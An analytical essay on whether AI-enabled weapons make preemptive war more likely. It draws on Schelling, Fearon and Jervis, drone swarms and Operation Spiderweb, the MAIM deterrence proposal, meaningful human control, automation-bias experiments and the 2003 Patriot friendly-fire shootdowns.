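ABC News (2026) quotes Rubio's claim that Iran had delegated orders to retaliate to its field commanders, so that its response was "automatic". Governments usually arrange such a response to deter an attack, because it would happen even if their leaders were killed. But if Rubio's account is accurate, the arrangement also convinced the Americans that Iran would fire on them as soon as Israel attacked, which gave them a reason to hit Iran's missiles first. Software that returned fire without orders could also give an opponent a reason to strike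 first.

### How rare preemption has been

Preemptive wars have been very rare. Betts cites a 1995 article in which the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in about a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. In 1914 the great powers' war plans depended on rapid mobilisation, so once one army began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow. In 1950 China feared that American troops would continue across its border, though Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have.

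Reiter argues that preemptive wars are rare largely for political reasons. A state that fires first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but its government decided not to strike first, partly because it feared losing American help. Betts instead emphasises that leaders can seldom tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or only taking precautions, so they usually wait.

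Lindley gives much higher figures, classifying between 19 and 33 percent of 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent. The study's databases do not record how imminent an attack seemed, so Lindley could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. They do record which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the existing order. Lindley treats all other states as "status quo" powers and assumes that any of them that attacked a revisionist state did so out of fear.

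| Who attacked first | Target was revisionist | Target was a status quo power |
|---|---|---|
| Revisionist state | 9 wars (possibly preemptive or preventive) | 53 wars (neither) |
| Status quo power | 15 wars (preemptive or preventive) | 2 wars (probably preemptive or preventive) |

The lower estimate, 19 percent, counts only the 15 clearest wars, and the upper estimate, 33 percent, adds the 11 doubtful ones. To narrow this range, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. In the 15 clearest wars, the attacker had on average about 45 percent of the two sides' combined power. Revisionists that attacked status quo powers had about 70 percent. Adding the 11 doubtful wars raised the average only to 48 percent, about what one would expect if eight of the 11 were also preemptive or preventive. That makes 23 wars, or 29 percent of the total. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that weak attackers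 act from fear and strong ones from ambition.

Whether a war counts as preemptive or preventive depends heavily on how it is coded. The First World War does not count, because the databases list Austria-Hungary as both the revisionist and the attacker. China's intervention in Korea has no separate entry because it came during a war that North Korea had started. The 1967 war counts if the initiator is the state that first attacked in strength (Israel), but not if it is the state that made the first military threat or move (Syria, according to one database). The Vietnam War also counts, although Lindley expects many analysts to object.

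The two studies are therefore compatible. Reiter's three wars would be about 4 percent of Lindley's 79, so most of the wars in Lindley's estimate must have been preventive or misclassified. Gray finds a preventive motive in almost every war.

Reiter's count weakens the argument that AI weapons could lead to preemptive strikes. Nuclear missiles also made speed an advantage, and Cold War strategists worried constantly about mistaken preemption, but none of the three wars began that way. This suggests that weapons alone seldom push leaders into a first strike. But the count is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out crises that nearly became wars, and one of the three wars killed millions of people. Betts's explanation also depends on leaders having time to wait and see.

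### When an attack gives no warning

Large attacks have usually required visible preparations, such as calling up reservists, moving troops to the border by train, and sending ships to sea. A swarm of AI-guided drones might need none of these. It could sit in containers within range of its targets and look the same in peacetime as a minute before launch. Ukraine came close to this in Operation Spiderweb, when it launched drones from trucks, although it was already at war with Russia.

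A calculation shows how much warning the defender would lose if the enemy's force always looked the same. Suppose the enemy has a 1 percent chance of attacking in each week of a tense period. An enemy who is about to attack mobilises visibly 90 percent of the time, and an enemy who isn't does so 5 percent of the time, as a precaution or an exercise. If the defender sees a mobilisation, the chance of an attack rises to about 15 percent. If the defender sees none, it falls to about 0.1 percent. If the force always looks the same, the defender learns nothing from watching it, and the chance stays at 1 percent.

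The lack of warning signs could make a preemptive strike either more or less likely. The defender never sees the alarming signs that might provoke one, but a quiet week doesn't reassure it either. If a surprise attack would destroy only a few drones, a government can live with a 1 percent risk of attack each week. If it would destroy most of the country's forces, the government may not accept that risk for long, since it adds up to about a 41 percent chance of attack over a year. The government may then start to treat the enemy's ability to attack as proof that the enemy intends to.

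At that point preemption and prevention become hard to tell apart. In 1981 the United States said that the capacity to do harm was not enough to justify force. The State Department's 2026 opinion came closer to the opposite view, though only for nuclear weapons, arguing that the "last effective opportunity" for self-defence against a hostile state may come before that state has a nuclear weapon at all. Imminence then depends less on how soon the enemy will attack than on how long the defender can still prevent the attack. A government could extend this reasoning to AI weapons. By that logic, if a swarm can launch within seconds, the last safe opportunity to destroy it is always now, and almost any well-armed rival is a lawful target.

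Some warning signs would remain even with AI weapons. Countries could still see political acts such as Egypt's closure of the Strait of Tiran, whatever weapons their rivals had. An attack on all of a country's forces would also take far more than one swarm, and spies or satellites could still detect some of the ships, stockpiles and orders needed to launch it.

New weapons may also arrive with less warning. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) uses protein structure prediction as an example. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have become as accurate as those of AlphaFold, an AI system that arrived in 2020, until the 2070s. A military breakthrough could come just as suddenly, and a government that made one would try to keep it secret.

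### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A government that cannot tell how close its rival is to such a breakthrough may want to act early. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the fear that the United States could use AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way against every rival indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, partly because the United States would have to make itself nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that believed the danger was real could still attack while it had the chance.

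The United States could promise not to abuse its lead, and if its rivals believed the promise, both sides would avoid a war. But the stronger side cannot prove today that it will keep its word later, which is a commitment problem in the bargaining model of war. A government normally backs a promise with its reputation, but Patell and Guest point out that in this case the damage to its reputation would have to outweigh everything it could gain by dominating its rivals. A ruthless government could make the promise and break it once it was strong enough, and a sincere one could lose the next election or change its aims as its power grew.

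*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Opinions differ widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest are fairly hopeful that it can be avoided if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it against them. In that case a promise only has to make waiting look better than war, so it need not be fully convincing.

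The Cold War offers some evidence that waiting can be better than striking preventively. Several American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and others considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s. Betts notes that Stalin died within a few years and that China became a tacit American ally in the 1970s.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival gain sole control of an AI far more capable than humans. They could begin with spying and covert interference in the AI's training, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to join a dangerous race for dominance.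 The three proposed relying on this deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believed that it already roughly described relations between the great powers. To make it safer, they suggested that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to a rival's bid for dominance.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate, so it can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened. A state that relies on MAIM instead threatens a preventive attack on a rival that may not have attacked anyone, and it has to act before the rival's project succeeds. Uncertainty about when that will happen would push it to act early.

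The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough for this. A state might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake ordinary research for a breakthrough and start an unnecessary conflict. The secrecy that Generous and colleagues expect would make both mistakes more likely. Other critics doubt that sabotage would cause much delay, since developers can keep copies of their software and train it elsewhere. Iraq's recovery after Osirak gives their argument some support, although large data centres are harder to hide and replace than software.

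Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea later that year. They argued that threats are a better basis for peace than promises because states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. The two approaches would be hard to combine, because a government openly preparing to sabotage its rival's data centres will struggle to convince that rival of its restraint.

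## How AI weapons could reward striking first

A government that fears an attack has little reason to strike first unless it would fare much better than by waiting. The second claim in the argument is that AI weapons will increase this advantage. Strategists have studied the problem since the 1950s, mostly for nuclear bombers and missiles, and their models help identify which properties of a weapon affect the advantage of striking first.

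### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides that both preferred peace could reason their way into a war. He illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar will, and the burglar may guess that the householder has this fear and shoot first.

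A simple calculation shows when such a fear justifies an attack. Suppose a government loses nothing if peace holds, 40 if it strikes first, whatever its rival was planning, and 100 if its rival strikes first. If the rival has a chance *p* of striking, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first is the better choice once *p* passes 40 percent. Now suppose new weapons reduce the loss from striking first to 20, because fewer soldiers die in the attack, and raise the loss from being struck first to 120, because the attack destroys more of the victim's forces. The threshold falls to 20/120, or about 17 percent. Most of the fall comes from the smaller loss in striking first, which would lower the threshold to 20 percent by itself. The greater damage from being struck first would alone lower it only to 33 percent.

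Schelling found that mutual fear alone would not lead rational players who knew the risks to attack. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and suffering a surprise attack is worth −*h*. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. Restraint is the better choice as long as the rival's overall chance of attacking is below 1 − *h*. If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, for example, the threshold is 50 percent. When both sides' chances of an irrational or accidental attack are below the threshold, each can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so the fear of being feared does not make an attack more likely. When one side's chance is above it, both sides normally attack at once.

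The spiral of fear returns if the sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull, and a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid will demand less evidence before it launches, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and demands less evidence too. Schelling noted that a committee can behave similarly if its members have different thresholds for attacking, because growing fear makes a majority for attack more likely.

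Suppose each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and accepts another half a percentage point of risk of attacking by mistake for each point of danger from its rival. Each side's total chance of attacking then settles at 4 percent. If each side accepts 0.9 of a point instead, the chance settles at 20 percent, and if it accepts a full point or more, the chance keeps rising. At 20 percent, two nervous governments would hold back with the older weapons, for which the threshold for a deliberate attack is 40 percent, but would attack with the new ones, for which it is 17 percent.

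AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by recognising aircraft more reliably. But weapons that arrive within seconds leave less time to check an alarm, so a government would have to accept more false alarms to keep the same level of protection.

Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence before firing. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce because an inspector cannot observe how each side will interpret its warnings in a future emergency. With software, the rule for firing may be a number that an inspector could read, but Altmann and Sauer point out that a government could change the software back within minutes of an inspection.

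### Fearon's bargaining condition

Schelling's model leaves out the dispute itself. Fighting destroys things that two countries could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why governments may still fail to agree on one. One reason is that neither can trust the other not to attack first. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise to leave the other alone. They can't build trust through experience either, because trusting the wrong person once would get them killed.

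The condition for peace follows from what each side could get by attacking. Suppose countries A and B are dividing something worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it moves first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it moves second, and war costs the two countries *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. By attacking, A can expect *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, so it will reject any smaller share. B can expect 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub> by attacking, so it will not let A have more than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A peaceful division exists only if

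*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Two countries can keep a peaceful division of what they are disputing only if the advantage of striking first is no larger than their combined costs of war. If country A wins 60 percent of the time when it strikes first and 40 percent when it strikes second, and war costs each side 0.15 of the value of the disputed prize, any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize will keep the peace. If the probabilities are 70 and 30 percent and the costs are 0.1 each, A will insist on at least 0.6 and country B will concede at most 0.4, so no division will keep the peace. Both countries would still be better off with a peaceful compromise than with war, but neither could rely on the other to keep it.

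In this example, the change in probabilities matters more than the change in costs. Moving the probabilities to 70 and 30 percent eliminates every settlement, even at the original costs. Cutting the costs to 0.1 each at the original probabilities leaves exactly one, an equal split. Fearon shows that lower costs cannot create this problem by themselves, because even tiny costs leave some room for a deal if moving first makes no difference to who wins. This qualifies the earlier calculation, in which lower costs accounted for most of the added danger. That calculation took the rival's chance of attacking as given, without explaining why the rival would want to attack.

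Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every settlement. European leaders greatly overestimated the value of attacking first in July 1914, but even they did not conclude that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. They had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. Fearon thinks such advantages more often worsen other causes of war, by leaving less room for compromise when governments misjudge each other. This would also fit how rarely preemptive wars occur.

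Fearon is sceptical of Schelling's spiral too. If each side would attack only because it expected the other to, talking should resolve the problem. The political scientist Robert Powell had also argued in 1989 that rational adversaries would not enter such a spiral.

Secrecy may limit what negotiation can achieve. Before the war of 1904–05, Russia underestimated Japan's army, and Japan could not correct the mistake without revealing how it planned to win. A government with an effective drone swarm would face the same problem, because a convincing demonstration would help its rival prepare a defence.

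### Swarms, cheap drones and attacks on leaders

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons for expecting surprise attacks. Two of them, savings in lives and savings in money, reduce the cost of war in Fearon's terms. The third, swarms, could change the odds of winning, so it is the most important part of their argument. They concede that none of the three is radically new by itself, and that cheap weapons are not necessarily more likely to be used.

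A swarm can change the odds by saturating a defence with more weapons at once than the defender can shoot down. Davis (2025) explains the effect of cheap drones partly with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In their simplest form, these equations subtract the number of weapons the defender can stop from the number the attacker launches, and only the remainder does damage.

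In a simple example, two forces have ten trucks each. Every truck carries four attack drones and can shoot down three incoming ones, and it takes two hits to destroy a truck. The side that fires first launches 40 drones. The other side shoots down 30, and the remaining ten destroy five trucks. The five surviving trucks can launch only 20 drones in reply, and the first side can shoot down all of them. The first side has then destroyed half its enemy's trucks without losing any of its own. If both sides had fired at the same time, each would have lost five trucks.

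If each truck could shoot down four drones instead of three, the same attack would achieve nothing. The first side would have used up its drones, while its enemy would still have all 40. A small improvement in defence can therefore make an otherwise decisive first strike fail. Before a war, neither government can be sure which of these situations it is in.

Attacks on leaders and command posts could also increase the advantage of striking first, because a victim that loses its commanders or its communications may still have most of its weapons but be unable to use them together. Small drones carry only a few hundred grams of payload, but Altmann and Sauer argue that this would be enough to matter against a political leader, an antenna or a radar. Aircraft can carry the drones close to the target. In a demonstration that the US Department of Defense announced in January 2017, fighter jets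 released 103 Perdix micro-drones, which flew as a swarm.

AI mainly lets an attacker strike at a larger scale, since a small team could direct hundreds of drones without hundreds of pilots and radio links. AI weapons also keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, but cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already do that.

### Jervis's two questions

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of when weapons make peaceful states afraid of each other. His account centers on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In the early twentieth century, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its imports, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending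 and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Jervis combined the answers into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but states can often manage it |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but other states get some warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

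Jervis measures the advantage of attack partly by cost. If a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, it has a reason to build offensive weapons. By this measure, cheap drones can favour the attacker. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the cost of Iran's Shahed-136 drone at $20,000 to $50,000. Even Iran's ballistic missiles, at $1 million to $2 million, are far cheaper than the American Patriot and THAAD interceptors. But defenders can also intercept drones with cheap drones, which would narrow the cost gap.

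What happens in a crisis depends more on whether a state does better to attack or to wait with the weapons it already has. Jervis argues that states must use vulnerable weapons before the enemy destroys them, but that it matters where the weapons are vulnerable. A missile that is easy to shoot down in flight but safe in its silo gives neither side a reason to attack early, and neither do slow drones in well-hidden garages. Two swarms circling each other over a strait are far more dangerous, because each is vulnerable before it has attacked.

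AI may reduce the pressure to act early in cyber conflict. An attacker who has secretly broken into an enemy's network can lose that access at any moment, which is a reason to use it early. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that attackers who expected AI to get them in quickly would feel less pressure to use their access early and less need to break in as a precaution during a crisis.

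Distinguishing offence from defence was difficult long before AI. At the disarmament talks of the interwar years, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some cases were clear even without a precise boundary. A fort, for instance, cannot be used to invade another country. Jervis agreed that mobility and range often provide useful clues.

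Software makes such clues less useful. The same drone could guard an airbase or attack one, depending on its instructions, which a foreign observer cannot see. Range is still a useful clue, because a drone that can fly only ten kilometres cannot threaten a distant capital unless someone drives it there. Jervis adds that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. By that test, drones in disguised containers near an enemy's airfield are offensive, however short their range, but the disguise prevents the enemy from applying the test.

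Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of the four worlds, even though trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Its leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage, and this belief had much the same effect as if it had been true. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that unjustified fears of an AI-enabled first strike could likewise make states quick to attack in a crisis. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about which is stronger.

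Such mistakes could be more common at first. Horowitz writes that new technologies often go through a "hype" period in which people expect too much of them, sometimes followed by one in which people trust them too little. A government might therefore be most tempted by an AI-enabled first strike while the weapons are still unreliable. The same overconfidence in the technology could lead its rival to overestimate the danger.

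### The front in Ukraine

The ground war in Ukraine suggests that drones can help defenders. To take territory, an army has to gather soldiers and vehicles and move them across open ground, where drones can find and hit them. Davis argues that this is why cheap drones challenge the traditional principle of concentrating forces. Drones have not given either army a quick victory, and the full-scale war was in its fifth year by the summer of 2026.

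*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) proposes a test that supports this reading. Defence has the advantage if wars between roughly equal opponents are long and mostly attrition, and attack has it if they are short and decisive. By this test, defence dominates in Ukraine, although Russia is the larger power, and mines, artillery and fortifications also explain why the front moves slowly.

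Other analysts draw different conclusions from the same war. Kasapoglu writes that "hyperwar", in which AI and autonomous systems speed up every step from detection to attack, favours whichever side acts faster and on a larger scale. That would benefit an attacker who moved first, but also a defender who spotted the attack quickly. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) still leave open whether drones help defenders deter aggression.

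Drones might help prevent a war over Taiwan. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could increase an invader's losses, complicate its supply lines and make it less certain of success before it attacked. This would hold only if Taiwan could buy the drones cheaply, keep producing them under attack and adapt its tactics. *Swords and Shields* similarly finds that militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mostly for tactical defence, but that their overall effect will depend on their reliability and how militaries use them.

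The front in Ukraine is weaker evidence about surprise attacks. Jervis defines an offensive advantage as existing when it is easier to destroy the enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Drones may make it easier to destroy enemy forces without making it easier to take land. A state that could not capture a village might still be able to destroy many of its enemy's aircraft on the first morning of a war. It would then have a first-strike advantage without an advantage in conquest, and a government might want that in order to disarm or punish its rival.

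Even if AI weapons did favour attack, war might not become more frequent. Fearon found that European wars were less common between 1815 and 1914 than between 1648 and 1789, even though the later wars were shorter and more decisive, which suggests that attack was stronger. Fearon argues that decisive weapons make war riskier for leaders. A king in the earlier period could fight over a border province with little danger to his throne, whereas a ruler after Napoleon might lose everything. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of weapons, since much else changed between the two periods. It is also less reassuring about drones, which may let a leader start a war without expecting to risk much.

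### The raid on Russia's bombers

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid of 1 June 2025, is the best evidence so far that cheap drones can carry out a damaging surprise attack. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*, 117 drones attacked four Russian airfields simultaneously after more than a year and a half of secret preparation. Reuters' *Analysis-Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025) describes how the drones were launched from containers close to their targets. Border defences therefore could not stop them.

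Ukraine says that it destroyed 41 aircraft worth more than $7 billion. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) uses statements by foreign officials and satellite images to estimate that only 11 strategic bombers were destroyed. American University (2025) calculated that Ukraine's figure would be about a third of Russia's long-range strike fleet. On the same basis, 11 bombers would be closer to a tenth. Destroying either share with 117 small drones is remarkable, but neither loss comes close to disarming Russia.

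AI's contribution to this success is uncertain. American University describes the drones as remote-controlled by operators miles away. The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) reports Ukraine's claim that the drones used AI during at least part of the operation. Operators and onboard software shared the work, so both accounts can be true. The raid therefore shows that small drones can surprise a great power, but not that autonomous drones are much better at achieving surprise.

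The raid also depended on how Russia had parked its bombers. Fearon used almost the same example in 1997, writing that nuclear weapons favour defence if states keep them safe but could favour attack if they are on bombers "concentrated in exposed airfields". The victim can remove this kind of advantage by basing its bombers more carefully. Al Jazeera's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ drone assault forces Russia to shelter, move aircraft* reports that within days Russia began building shelters and moving its bombers. A second, similar raid would probably achieve less.

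The raid is limited evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Ukraine was already at war, so it did not risk starting one by attacking, and it prepared for far longer than most crises last. A government that suddenly became afraid could not improvise such an attack in a week. But it could put the containers in place years ahead and decide later whether to use them. If the enemy then found one container, the government would have to use the others quickly or risk losing them all.

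### Dispersed drones and retaliation

Small drones are easy to hide, which helps them attack by surprise but can also protect them from a surprise attack. A bomber needs a runway that satellites can photograph, but a small drone fits in a garage. Suppose a country hides 1,000 drones evenly across 100 places, and an enemy finds and destroys 80 of them. The country still has 200 drones, more than Ukraine used in its raid. An enemy that expected this would expect to gain much less by striking first. In Fearon's terms, spreading out the drones raises the country's chance of winning if the enemy strikes first, which leaves more room for a settlement.

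The first mover might also leave itself exposed, because it would have used many of its drones and revealed how they work. Jervis argues that states that can survive a surprise attack don't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the June 2025 raid, Russia still had most of its bombers and continued the war.

Schelling's model also implies that a state can be safer if its rival is hard to surprise. If the rival is confident that its forces would survive an attack, it has less reason to shoot first. Schelling compares this to partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them. By the same logic, a country that doesn't plan to attack might gain if its rival had better shelters.

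Drones dispersed across 100 places still need someone to tell them when to attack, so an enemy that cannot find them may attack the country's leaders and communication links instead. The country could keep its ability to retaliate by letting local commanders give the order, as Rubio said Iran had done, or by programming the drones to attack if they lose contact with headquarters. Under the second option, a broken radio link could start the retaliation by mistake.

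## What counts as human control of a weapon

The third claim in the argument is that the speed of AI weapons will push people out of decisions about force. Whether that is happening depends on what a person must contribute to a decision to count as controlling it. An officer who must press a button before a weapon fires has formal control of it, but pressing the button does little more than briefly delay the shot if the officer has two seconds to decide, sees only a coloured square on a map and has never known anyone to decline.

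"Meaningful human control" usually means that a person has the information and time to judge an attack, the authority to refuse it, and responsibility for the result. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into diplomacy in 2013, and Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* for making such control a legal duty.

A person has enough information if they know what the target is, what is near it, why the software proposed it and how often the software is wrong. The software's own confidence score may not show how often it is wrong. Air Force Times describes an American targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting about 90 percent confidence. Someone who saw only that score would have been worse informed than someone who saw no score.

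Time to decide gives a person control only if they can use that time to check the strike and can then refuse it. A sergeant who recognises a school on the screen but cannot halt the strike does not have control, and neither does one who could halt it but expects to be punished for slowing the campaign.

Responsibility means that an identifiable person must answer for the attack. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes an accountability gap that opens when software contributes to a judgment, because it makes no sense to hold a machine responsible. Poor records widen the gap. In February 2024 an American officer said that machine learning had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused a civilian casualty. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports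 that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a looser standard in 2018. Under this standard, people control a system if it responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and if its actions can be traced to someone who understood it and accepted responsibility. People could therefore have meaningful control over a missile that finds its own target, and pressing the button might not be enough to give someone control. The standard captures what people care about, but inspectors would find it much harder to check than whether an officer had ten minutes and a recent photograph.

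### One attack and the decision to go to war

Controlling an attack is different from controlling whether a country is at war. When Ukraine reportedly sent ten autonomous drones against Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, nobody chose which soldiers they would hit. Ukraine's government still controlled its decision to fight, and could have stopped using such drones the next day.

A government can lose control of a war even when people control every attack. In 1931, officers of a Japanese army stationed in Manchuria blew up a section of railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese saboteurs and used the explosion as a pretext to seize the region. The government in Tokyo had not chosen the war and could not stop it. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would not have helped, because people already planned and ordered every attack.

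When two countries are not yet fighting, losing human control of a single attack can start a war by mistake. During a war, the same loss of control is more likely to kill the wrong people than to change what governments decide. Nearly all the evidence about human control of AI weapons comes from wars already under way, so it is more useful for understanding civilian deaths and friendly fire than how wars begin.

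### Speed, broken links and long target lists

In missile defence, the time available to respond depends on how far away the missile is detected and how fast it flies. A missile that a ship's radar detects 25 kilometres away arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in about 28 seconds at 900. In that time, the crew must identify the missile and leave enough time for their own weapon to reach it. Navies accepted automatic guns decades ago for this reason.

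A building does not move, so an attacker can usually take another hour to check what it is. Commanders hurry for other reasons, such as to hit an enemy before it recovers. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war with Iran, said that AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". That speed may be an advantage, but commanders choose it, and they can make exceptions for targets near homes.

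Jamming takes away control even when there is time for a person to decide. A drone's designers must choose in advance what it will do if it loses contact with its operator. It could turn back, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or look for a target by itself. Continuing preserves the operator's choice of target but removes the chance to call off the attack if a bus drives up. Looking for a new target also leaves the choice of target to software. An army whose drones keep turning back under jamming has a strong reason to let them continue or find their own targets.

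Longer target lists can have a similar effect. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Suppose each target used to take 100 minutes of work, three of them spent on analysis. If software did all the collecting, a commander could choose to have an analyst study each target for the full 100 minutes, or study 33 times as many targets for three minutes each.

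Militaries seem to have used much of the time saved to process more targets per person. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of American army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If Cukor's percentages applied to the older cell, the new one would have had only about a third as much human analysis per target, even if its staff spent no time collecting data. This calculation is rough, because many of the 2,000 probably did other work. CSIS, however, concludes that the software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

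The more targets a military strikes, the more accurate its decisions also need to be. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before. If one strike in 100 used to be a mistake, the rate would have to fall to one in 1,000 to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. A military could therefore lower its error rate and still hit more schools by mistake.

### Experiments on automation bias

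Automation bias can make a person useless as a check on a machine even when there is time to review its decisions. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment with 25 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. An automated message warned of an engine fire, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Nearly all the pilots who received the warning shut down the engine, and some later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors. But telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance, which was meant to make them feel accountable,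 had no significant effect. This suggests that making an officer sign for each strike may not be enough to make the officer check it.

The largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), used members of the public. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from a person or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Many officers may be in the group that knew a little after a short course on new software.

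In an experiment published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands and found that they were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. The officials may have been wary because the experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to accuse families wrongly of benefit fraud. The experiment also concerned a routine personnel decision, with nobody's life at stake.

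These results show that automation bias is common among trained people but depends on experience and circumstances. None of the three experiments tested soldiers who feared for their lives. Horowitz hopes that early swings between too much and too little trust will give way to "calibration", in which users trust a system about as much as its reliability justifies. Major software updates could interrupt that process because each may change which mistakes the system makes.

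### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system is the best-documented case from combat. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed and course. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery did not receive the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly. Its crew thought they were the target and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

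A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the crew had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had poor access to information about other aircraft in the area. The crew formally controlled the launch but lacked information and had too little time to get it.

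On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 fighter for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explains that an officer had ordered the launchers to be ready but had not ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

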